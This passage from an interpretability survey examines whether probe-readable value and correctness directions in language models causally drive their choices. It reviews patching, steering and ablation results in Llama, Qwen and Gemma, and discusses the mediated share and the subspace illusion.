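To test whether the models use the correctness signal, Wong and colleagues exchanged only the coordinate along the probe's direction. They did this at the newlines after the correct option and one other option. The recipient differed from the donor in one of two ways: those options had exchanged letters, or they had exchanged texts. The researchers matched the newlines either by letter or by text, and scored how much of the donor's answer letter the patch restored, where 1 is a full restoration:

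| Difference between prompts | Newlines matched by | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters exchanged | letter | 0.870 | 0.450 |
| Letters exchanged | text | −0.01 | 0.047 |
| Texts exchanged | letter | 0.747 | 0.380 |
| Texts exchanged | text | −0.281 | −0.003 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is coupled to the letter. But the coordinate may only mark an option as correct, which is a simpler explanation and fits most of the table. Suppose the donor lists white as A and grey as B, and the recipient lists grey as A and white as B. Matching by text copies the mark for white onto white, which is correct in both prompts, so nothing should change. Matching by letter copies that mark onto grey, which is now option A, so the model should answer "A". A mark with no information about letters would therefore produce the same contrast. It would not explain the −0.281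 in Llama, which means the patch pushed the donor letter's score further down.

This is the paper's most encouraging result for finding option values. A single coordinate at the option boundaries, learned from one set of questions, had a large effect on the answer in one model and a moderate effect in the other. A model could represent an option's value the same way, with a higher coordinate for the poem than for the bug fix. But a mark for correctness could be all-or-nothing, while a model would need a graded scale of preference to rank many tasks consistently.

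Another test copied the whole state at the same newlines between prompts that had the same options in the same places but with the letters exchanged. Each newline received the state from the newline after the same option text. This patch restored the donor's letter completely in Llama (1.02) and mostly in Qwen (0.760), so the newline after an option must also carry its letter. A whole-state patch there could therefore flip a preference answer by moving only the letter.

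### An early winner with no causal effect

Wong and colleagues got a different result when they exchanged the part of the state that the winner probe reads, which spans up to four dimensions. The exchange had almost no effect at the newline after the last option or at the word "Answer". Its effect grew at the colon and rose sharply at the final "(", the answer position.

Part of the early failure is expected. If the prompts differ only in their letters, the winner has the same position in both, so exchanging a signal that encodes this position should have no effect even if the model relies on it. But the effect was also negligible when the prompts differed in their texts, which changes the winner's position. There is therefore a real conflict between what can be read after the last option and what controls the answer.

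Wong and colleagues suggest that the models store evaluations while reading the options and only near the end convert them into a form that controls the answer. They warn against reading too much into the contrast between the two patches, because one changes a single direction and the other changes several. A failed patch doesn't prove that the signal is unused, since the patch may have been too narrow to capture it. Here, though, the narrower patch worked and the wider one failed, so the number of directions doesn't obviously explain the contrast.

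The location of the patches may matter more. The correctness patch changed the newlines after two options, while the early winner patch changed only the newline after the last one. Perhaps the model marks each option separately, and the answer position uses all the marks directly. The winner would then be decodable after the last option only as a by-product, and changing it there would have little effect on the answer. Or the model may use a winner signal at that newline, but along different directions from those the probe found.

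#### Evidence for marks on each option

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a mechanism of this kind in models from the Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. They put either a neutral sentence or an argument for a wrong answer before the options of a factual question. For questions where the argument changed the model's answer, they patched between the two versions.

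A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. They attend from the last token to one option and copy a code for it, whichever option it is. In Llama-3, restoring the output of one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average. Restoring only that head's attention pattern raised it by 42.10 points, so the argument had mostly changed which option the head selected, not what it copied.

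A single direction at the end of each option largely controls that selection. The models chose an option more often when Sun and colleagues raised its coordinate along this direction in the heads' keys. Earlier heads, which attend to keywords in the persuasive passage, change this coordinate at the option tokens.

This design is closer to a preference experiment than the others, because the option's text stays the same while earlier text makes the model favour it more or less. The direction may still track how strongly the passage points to an option rather than how good the model represents it to be. The order and labels also stay fixed within each pair, so the patches can't show whether the heads copy an option's position or its letter.

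#### When the question comes last

A model can mark an option as correct while processing it only if the question comes before it. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studied tasks in which a model picks the list item that meets some condition. When the question came first, the model stored a mark at each item for whether it matched. Swapping two items' marks along with the main patch made the model pick the wrongly marked item when the patch was in early layers. When the question came last, certain attention heads instead searched the list at the end of the prompt. The paper's project page reports that these heads' influence fell to near zero when the question came first.

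An undated LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It examines three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a type of question, all with at least 90% accuracy whether the question came before or after the options. Nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders. When the question comes last, the option tokens can't contain a mark for correctness because they come before it, so the post concludes that such a mark can't be the main mechanism.

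The two findings are compatible if the shared heads mainly fetch the label. Both orders require that step, and the model could pick the winner in different ways before reaching it. The post acknowledges that a circuit using correctness marks might rely on the same heads.

The post also gives a case where the model can't make such a mark even when the question comes first. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't mark the first hand as the winner before reading the second.

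### When a label lookup looks like a comparison

In a hypothetical example, a model prefers the poem to the bug fix whichever task is listed first. At layer 15, on the newline after the second task, the model determines whether the preferred task is first or second. This information reaches the answer position at layer 20. At layer 26, one head attends to the preferred task's label and copies it.

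A researcher now patches the heads at the answer position between the two orders. Patching the head in layer 26 changes the answer from "A" to "B" in every pair, and no other head has nearly as large an effect. This head always attends to the label of the preferred task. The comparison ended eleven layers earlier, so it would be a mistake to conclude that this head compares the tasks. The head would behave the same way if the question were "Which letter is beside the poem?", which involves no preference, so running that question as a control would reveal the mistake.

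#### Varying the labels

The donor with renamed labels, X for the poem and Y for the bug fix, can separate choosing an option from producing its label within the preference task. The model chooses the poem in both prompts, so a patch that changes the answer from "A" to "X" must have affected the label. In the imagined model, copying the answer position's state at layer 20 leaves the answer as "A", and copying it after layer 26 produces "X".

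If the donor also reverses the tasks, the patched answer should be "B" from layer 20 through layer 26 and "Y" after that. The layers that produce "B" carry a choice that the model hasn't yet turned into a letter. In Gemma-3-27B, the end-of-turn state flipped most choices even when the labels differed, so it probably also carries the choice before it becomes a letter.

The new labels should be chosen carefully, since models treat some symbols differently from others. Chinchilla has heads that mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B shows an early preference for "A" at layer 20. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Four of its heads reliably attended to one label more than the others, but the gap between that label and the runner-up varied with the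 set of symbols. Patching between two label sets may therefore transfer a difference in how strongly the heads respond to the symbols. Rare letters can also require a late correction that ordinary letters don't, as in Olmo.

It is safer to use several familiar label sets and to assign each label to each slot equally often, so that some prompts list the poem first as B and the bug fix second as A. Before patching, the researcher should check that the model picks the same task under every label set.

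#### Asking for the text of the option

A prompt can also avoid labels by ending with "Copy out the task you would rather do" instead of "Answer with one letter". If everything before that instruction is the same, the states at the option tokens are identical in both formats. If a patch at those tokens changes the choice only when the model answers with a letter, it probably affected the label and not the value of the task.

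The two prompts in this test need to differ in which task the model prefers. Swapping the order of the tasks is no longer enough, because a model that prefers the poem will begin its answer with "Write" in both orders. The earlier prompts about finding pottery or poetry tedious would work, since they change the preferred task but keep the tasks, slots and labels the same. If a patch between them moves the answer from "A" to "B" in one format and from "Write" to "Fix" in the other, a change in label lookup can't explain both results.

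Text answers have problems too. Two tasks may begin with the same word, and, as in Eliasof's experiment, copied states may make a task's words more probable whether or not the model prefers that task. Agreement between the two formats is therefore better evidence than either result alone.

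## Whether the readable value direction carries the causal weight

Adding a value direction to the option tokens gave almost complete control over Gemma-3-27B's choices. That doesn't show that the direction does the same work when nobody intervenes. Four claims about a value direction are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test:

- **The value is readable.** A probe predicts the values of options outside its training set.
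- **Adding the direction changes the choice.** The test is steering.
- **Removing the direction changes the choice.** The researcher sets the coordinate along the direction to zero, leaves the rest of the state alone and counts how many answers change.
- **The natural difference between two prompts acts through the direction.** The researcher takes two prompts that lead to different choices, copies only the coordinate along the direction from one run to the other, and compares the effect with that of copying the whole state.

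Only the claim about natural differences describes how the model ordinarily chooses. If the model picks the poem in one prompt and the bug fix in another, some difference between its states in the two runs produces the different answers. The claim is about how much of that difference lies along the value direction. Steering can't measure this, because the researcher decides how far to push the state along that direction. Removing the direction can't either, because the model may hold the same information along other directions, or may choose differently only because the edit damaged it.

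### The mediated share

The *mediated share* is the effect of patching only the value coordinate, divided by the effect of copying the whole state at the same layer and positions:

share = (LD coordinate − LD recipient) / (LD whole state − LD recipient)

LD is the logit difference in each run. The denominator is the effect of copying the whole state, not the full gap between the two prompts, because copying the state at one position rarely closes all of it. If copying the whole state closes 60% of the gap and copying the coordinate closes 30%, the share is 0.5.

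The numbers in this example are invented. Two prompts, a recipient and a donor, offer the poem as A and the bug fix as B. An earlier sentence makes the poem attractive in the recipient and unattractive in the donor. At the poem's tokens, the coordinate along the value direction is +1 in the recipient and −1 in the donor. Each unit along the direction changes the logit difference by 0.3.

| Intervention at the poem's tokens | Movement along the direction | Logit difference | Answer |
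|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +2.0 | "A" |
| Steer by −10 units | −10 | −1.0 | "B" |
| Remove the coordinate | −1 | +1.7 | "A" |
| Copy only the donor's coordinate | −2 | +1.4 | "A" |
| Copy the donor's whole state | −2, plus all other differences | −1.0 | "B" |

The share is (1.4 − 2.0) / (−1.0 − 2.0) = 0.2, so four-fifths of the natural effect passes through other directions, even though a probe can separate the two prompts perfectly and steering can reverse the choice. Steering works here because it moves the state five times as far along the direction as switching between the prompts does.

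The same reasoning holds for any small change. Let Δ be the donor's state minus the recipient's, u the value direction scaled to length 1, and g the gradient of the logit difference, meaning how fast it changes as the state moves in each direction. Then, approximately:

effect of the whole state = g·Δ

effect of the value coordinate = (g·u)(u·Δ)

The factor u·Δ is how far the two prompts differ along the direction, which a probe can detect. The factor g·u is how strongly the output responds to movement along that direction, which steering measures. Both can be well above zero while their product is only a small part of g·Δ.

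Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that under this approximation the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. This suggests a second patch that copies everything except the value coordinate. In the example, this patch should change the logit difference by −2.4. If it instead produced the full −3.0 change alone, the coordinate would be redundant once the rest of the state was in place.

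The share can exceed 1 if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction. It is meaningless when patching the whole state has no effect, as in the last-token test on promised pain and pleasure.

### Removing the direction in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues subtracted the component along the value direction from the residual stream at every token, in one or more layers, while the model chose between pairs of tasks. For each pair, they compared the model's most frequent choice out of three samples with its choice without the removal. The choices matched in 98 to 99% of pairs at every layer they tested, including layer 23, where steering works best. When they repeated the removal with five random directions, agreement fell to between 75% and about 96%.

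If the choice depended on this direction alone, removing it would leave the model with no preference between the tasks, and many answers would change. The choice is therefore unlikely to depend on it alone at the layers tested. But the result doesn't mean the mediated share is zero. In the invented example, the share was 0.2, and removing the direction lowered the logit difference from 2.0 to 1.7 without changing the answer. Measuring the logit difference would reveal such drops.

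#### Redundant coding

Gilg and colleagues' simplest interpretation is that the model spreads the choice over enough other directions that it doesn't need this one. They have some evidence that value information is redundant. They removed the probe's direction from saved layer-32 states, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted value almost as well on familiar kinds of task. On topics left out of training, however, accuracy collapsed after the first removal, so the later probes seem to rely on features that accompany value only within particular topics. But when the model played other characters, the second probe's direction predicted their preferences nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58, so the evidence for a full second copy of value is mixed.

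Redundancy can also arise from the way probes work. Suppose one coordinate of the state holds v + n, where v is the value and n is an unrelated quantity, and another coordinate holds n alone. The most accurate probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), even though a change in value moves only the first coordinate. Removing the component along (1, −1) leaves v/2 + n in both coordinates. Later layers can still use the value, but with more interference from n.

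#### Too small an edit

Gilg and colleagues also consider that removing any one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. But removing a single random direction changed up to a quarter of the choices, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

But the control matched only the length of the directions, so the removals could take away different amounts of the state. Residual-stream vectors can have large components that barely vary between prompts. A random direction will usually overlap with these components a little, but they don't help a probe predict value. Removing a random direction may therefore change the state more than removing the value direction. A fairer control would subtract the same amount in both cases.

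Random directions disturbed choices in the removal test but had no effect in the steering test because the two tests measured different things. The removal test counted every changed choice. The steering test measured whether the model moved towards the steered task, so disturbances that favour either task equally cancel out.

#### A direction the model can use but doesn't need

The model may respond to the direction without normally relying on it. In that case, g·u is large but u·Δ is small at the option tokens, so there is little to remove. If the coding is redundant, the tokens of liked and disliked tasks should differ substantially along the direction. Measuring that difference in unsteered prompts would help separate the two explanations.

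Another weakness of the layer 23 result is that Gilg and colleagues don't specify whether the direction they removed came from that layer's own probe, as it did in the steering test. Probes at different layers find closely matching directions only from about layer 26 onward. If the removed direction came from the layer 32 probe, much of the direction that steers choices at layer 23 may have remained.

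### The pilot in Qwen-3.5-122B

Gilg and colleagues also tried to steer Qwen-3.5-122B, where the probe reads value better than in Gemma but barely affects the choice:

| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between probe and fitted values | 0.874 | 0.946 |
| Change in the chance of choosing the steered task | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The Qwen figures come from a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. At the six layers tested, the change ranged from −0.05 to +0.06. At layer 38, where the probe was most accurate, raising the steering strength from 0.1 to 2 times the average length of the state did not steadily increase the change, which stayed between 0.05 and 0.17. Refusals were three to four times as common as in Gemma.

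Ten pairs are too few to distinguish 0.06 from zero, but enough to show that none of these layers behaves like layer 23 in Gemma. Good decoding therefore didn't predict effective steering.

However, the pilot may have missed the right layers. Gemma's causal window covers about 27% to 42% of its depth. The nearest layers tested in Qwen were at 25% and 50%, so a window as narrow as Gemma's could have fallen between them. The layer with the best probe was at 79%, while steering in Gemma collapses above about 56%.

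Gilg and colleagues point to a different explanation. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative subnetworks. Earlier work found that steering along one direction has weaker effects in such models. Testing the layers between 25% and 50% with more pairs would be a good first step to decide between the two explanations.

### Agents that choose the worse action

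Mixture-of-experts designs can't be the whole explanation for poor steering, because it also occurs in Qwen2.5 models, which don't use them. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B as agents that choose one action at a time in two environments:

- In Grid, the model has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every free cell and obstacle found so far.
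- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model has 15 steps to search, click and buy a product. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the product matches the request.

In this study, "value" measures how well an action serves the task and isn't fitted to the model's choices. In Grid, it depends on the remaining distance to the goal, with undiscovered cells treated as free. In WebShop, it is the average final reward over 40 continuations in which the model clicks a given product and then continues on its own.

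#### Right probe, wrong choice

The Grid probe reads the final token of the prompt and predicts the values of all four moves. The WebShop probe compares two products, using the average state over the tokens of each product's identifier in the list of possible clicks. This table gives the share of decisions where the probe favoured the better action but the model chose a worse one:

| Model | Grid | WebShop |
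|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 34.2% | 39.8% |

The model was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8% of decisions in Grid and 8.3% to 12.7% in WebShop.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the values but don't reliably use them. In WebShop, the models picked the better of two products only 49% to 55% of the time, close to chance, while the probe was right in 80% to 84% of cases. But the probes may be computing values that the models don't compute. The WebShop probe learned from examples which product features predict reward, so it could combine purely descriptive features into a value.

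The evidence in Grid is better, because the probe still works when obstacles make the straight-line direction misleading. But the states contain most of the map, so a linear probe trained on the map would be a fairer baseline than straight-line distance.

#### Steering with the probe and with natural differences

Luo and colleagues then edited the states to favour the action that the probe ranked higher, and measured how fast that action's log-odds rose as the edit got stronger. They made the edit at the final token in Grid and at the two candidates' tokens in WebShop, where they added half of the edit to one product's identifier and subtracted half from the other's. The WebShop design resembles steering both tasks in Gemma.

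One kind of edit followed the probe's direction. The other, which they call Natural Value Transport, reverses the probe's task by predicting differences in state from differences in value. It fits a matrix B that minimises

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where Δv is a difference in value, Δh is the corresponding difference in state, and λ keeps B small. (The full version also weights the comparisons.) To steer, the researchers multiply B by the change in value they want. The Grid examples pair two prompts that differ only in whether one cell is free or an obstacle. The WebShop examples pair two products on the same page.

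The two edits can point in different directions. In the earlier example, where one coordinate is v + n and the other is n, the probe's direction is (1, −1). A change in value moves the state along (1, 0), which is the direction a map from value to state would give.

Edits along the probe's direction had little effect when Luo and colleagues scaled them to the intended change in value. When they made these edits as long as the transport edits, some layers responded, but inconsistently. Natural Value Transport moved the choice more consistently, mainly in late layers. Random directions and scrambled versions of the map did not reproduce this pattern.

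The WebShop comparison nearly measures the mediated share defined above. The scaled probe edit is exactly the component of the transport edit along the probe's direction. The transport edit had a clear effect and the scaled probe edit had little, so most of the effect must have come from other directions. The match isn't exact because the transport edit contains only the part of the natural difference that the map associates with value.

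Luo and colleagues also used the probe to choose actions throughout an episode and the transport edit to promote them. In Grid, success rose from 14% to 30% in the 7B model, from 58% to 64% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% in the 32B model. Average reward in WebShop rose by between 0.03 and 0.09. Some of the Grid improvement may have come from a rule the researchers also applied, which replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the probe's best valid move.

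#### What the transport edits may be changing

These edits were much larger than natural differences in value. One unit of edit in Grid is meant to produce a difference of one step between two moves. Two of the three models received 12.5 units in the full episodes, but opposite corners of the map are only 8 steps apart without obstacles. The results show that the models can respond to these directions, but not that ordinary differences in value act through them.

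In Grid, marking a cell as an obstacle changes the values of the moves and often the model's answer too. In late layers, the state at the final token may already contain the answer, so a map fitted to differences between these states could learn to promote that answer directly rather than through the values. Fitting the map only to pairs where the values changed but the answer stayed the same would help rule this out.

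In WebShop, the edited tokens spell the identifier that the model must copy when it clicks, so they act as labels. The edits worked at layer 21 of 28 in the 7B model and layer 51 of 64 in the 32B model, proportionally much later than the steering window in Gemma. The edits may therefore have changed which identifier the model copied rather than how it valued the products.

### How a one-direction patch can mislead

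Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to demonstrate the subspace illusion, in which a one-direction patch works through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output from them as

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output therefore equals the input, and only h₃ passes the input to the output. h₁ is *disconnected*, since it varies with the input but does not affect the output. h₂ is *dormant*, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

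Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the recipient's coordinate along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ with the donor's gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output even though h₃ hasn't changed. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does nothing. The diagonal patch works because h₁ differs between the runs, and patching along the diagonal uses that difference to change h₂, which affects the output.

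The mediated share here is 1, since copying the whole state also gives 5. A high share therefore doesn't prove that a direction carries the signal in an ordinary run.

#### A case in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it to the hidden units of the one-position network in layer 8, and separately to the residual stream after that layer. A fall of 100% in the logit difference makes the two names equally likely, and a larger fall makes the wrong name more likely.

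| What they patched at the last token | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| One direction in the one-position network | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| All hidden units of the one-position network | −8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

In the one-position network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Patching all the hidden units slightly helped the model give the right name. The network has many directions that can't influence its output, because its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 outputs. The researchers found effective directions even after replacing the network's weights with random ones.

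They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion and recommend searching there. In their test, every direction in it could affect at least one later component, and the patch worked almost as well after they removed the part of the trained direction that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads. The value directions tested in Gemma and in the agents are all in the residual stream, which makes a pure illusion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

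#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Makelov and colleagues had conceded part of the first point. If one rotates the coordinates of the tiny network, the diagonal carries the signal and the other two directions become the disconnected and dormant ones. One could also describe the layer in GPT-2 small as containing two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely because they predict such a direction in almost every one-position network that lies between two communicating components. It would be a remarkable coincidence if strong signals canceled almost exactly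 in all of those places.

Part of the disagreement is over what to call an "illusion", which experiments can't settle. For locating a value comparison, it is more useful to ask how much of a direction's effect the model produces at that place in an ordinary run, and an experiment can measure this.

#### How often a part exceeds the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching a single trained direction with patching the whole state at the same layer and position. They tested six models of up to 1 billion parameters on tasks such as subject–verb agreement and sentiment. Patching the single direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

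They explain the excess with a two-dimensional example. Suppose the donor and recipient differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output responds equally to both coordinates, so g = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two runs don't differ. Copying the perpendicular component has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects sum to 1.

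Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to make the donor's answer as likely as possible. This objective caused most of the excess, which disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole-state effect instead. Excluding the name task, the difference between two average states, which needs no such training, had 0.88 times the whole-state effect in total.

This is reassuring about value probes, which are trained to predict value from states, not to change the answer. It calls for caution about the trained search for a pointer in multiple-choice questions, where copying only the part of the state that Mueller and colleagues found also outperformed copying the whole state.

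At 4,300 sites, a trained direction changed the output, although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of the directions' effects were small. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed 75% of the total effect, so these directions worked largely by changing where later positions attended.

The tests used patches between real prompts in base models, which lack the instruction training that chat models receive. The numbers therefore don't apply directly to steering or to choices in chat models.

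#### Checks for a value direction

For a value direction, these findings lead to four checks:

1. Copy the whole state at the same layer and positions. If this has no effect, an effect of the value coordinate isn't evidence that the model uses that place.
2. Report the mediated share with an interval. Don't count the part above 1 as extra evidence for the direction.
3. Repeat the value patch with all later attention patterns held at their values from the recipient run. This shows whether the patch works by redirecting attention.
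4. Copy everything except the value coordinate, and trace which later components respond to the coordinate. A direction that carries option value should affect the components that the whole-state patch affects.

The first three follow recommendations by Tanyel and Ayvaz, who also recommend comparing the direction's effect with the larger of two whole-state effects: the effect of patching the site alone, and the effect the site adds when patched together with another part of the sentence. This matters for options described in several words, because a token may have an effect only in combination with others.

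### Value directions at the option tokens

No published study appears to have measured what share of the effect of preference on choice passes through a fitted preference direction at the option tokens. Indirect evidence from Gemma suggests that the share is low for the direction tested. If most of a natural difference in preference passed through that direction at layer 23, removing it there should have changed more than 1 or 2% of choices, at least among close pairs. The share could still be moderate if the model encodes preference redundantly, because the direction could then contribute to ordinary choices even though removing it changes few of them.

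The option tokens may represent value along a different direction, so a low share for this one wouldn't show that they lack a value signal. Training a new probe on option tokens in choice prompts would test for another direction. So would fitting a map from option value to option-token states, as Luo and colleagues did for task value, but using the tokens that describe the options rather than their labels.

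In multiple-choice questions, a single coordinate at the option boundary can sometimes carry much of the causal effect of correctness. If the scores that Wong and colleagues report for one coordinate and for the whole state are comparable, the coordinate accounts for about 0.42 of the whole-state effect in Qwen3-8B when two options exchange texts. The same calculation gives 4.2 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because copying the whole state worked unusually badly, so that figure is of little use for estimating how much of the correctness signal the coordinate carries.

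For preferences, the share could be measured directly with the two patches already proposed for the pottery and poetry prompts, one of the whole state and one of the value coordinate. Even a high share would not show what the coordinate represents. In Gemma, the same probe also separates true statements from false ones, with average scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart, so the direction may represent something broader than preference between tasks, such as whether the model endorses what it is reading.
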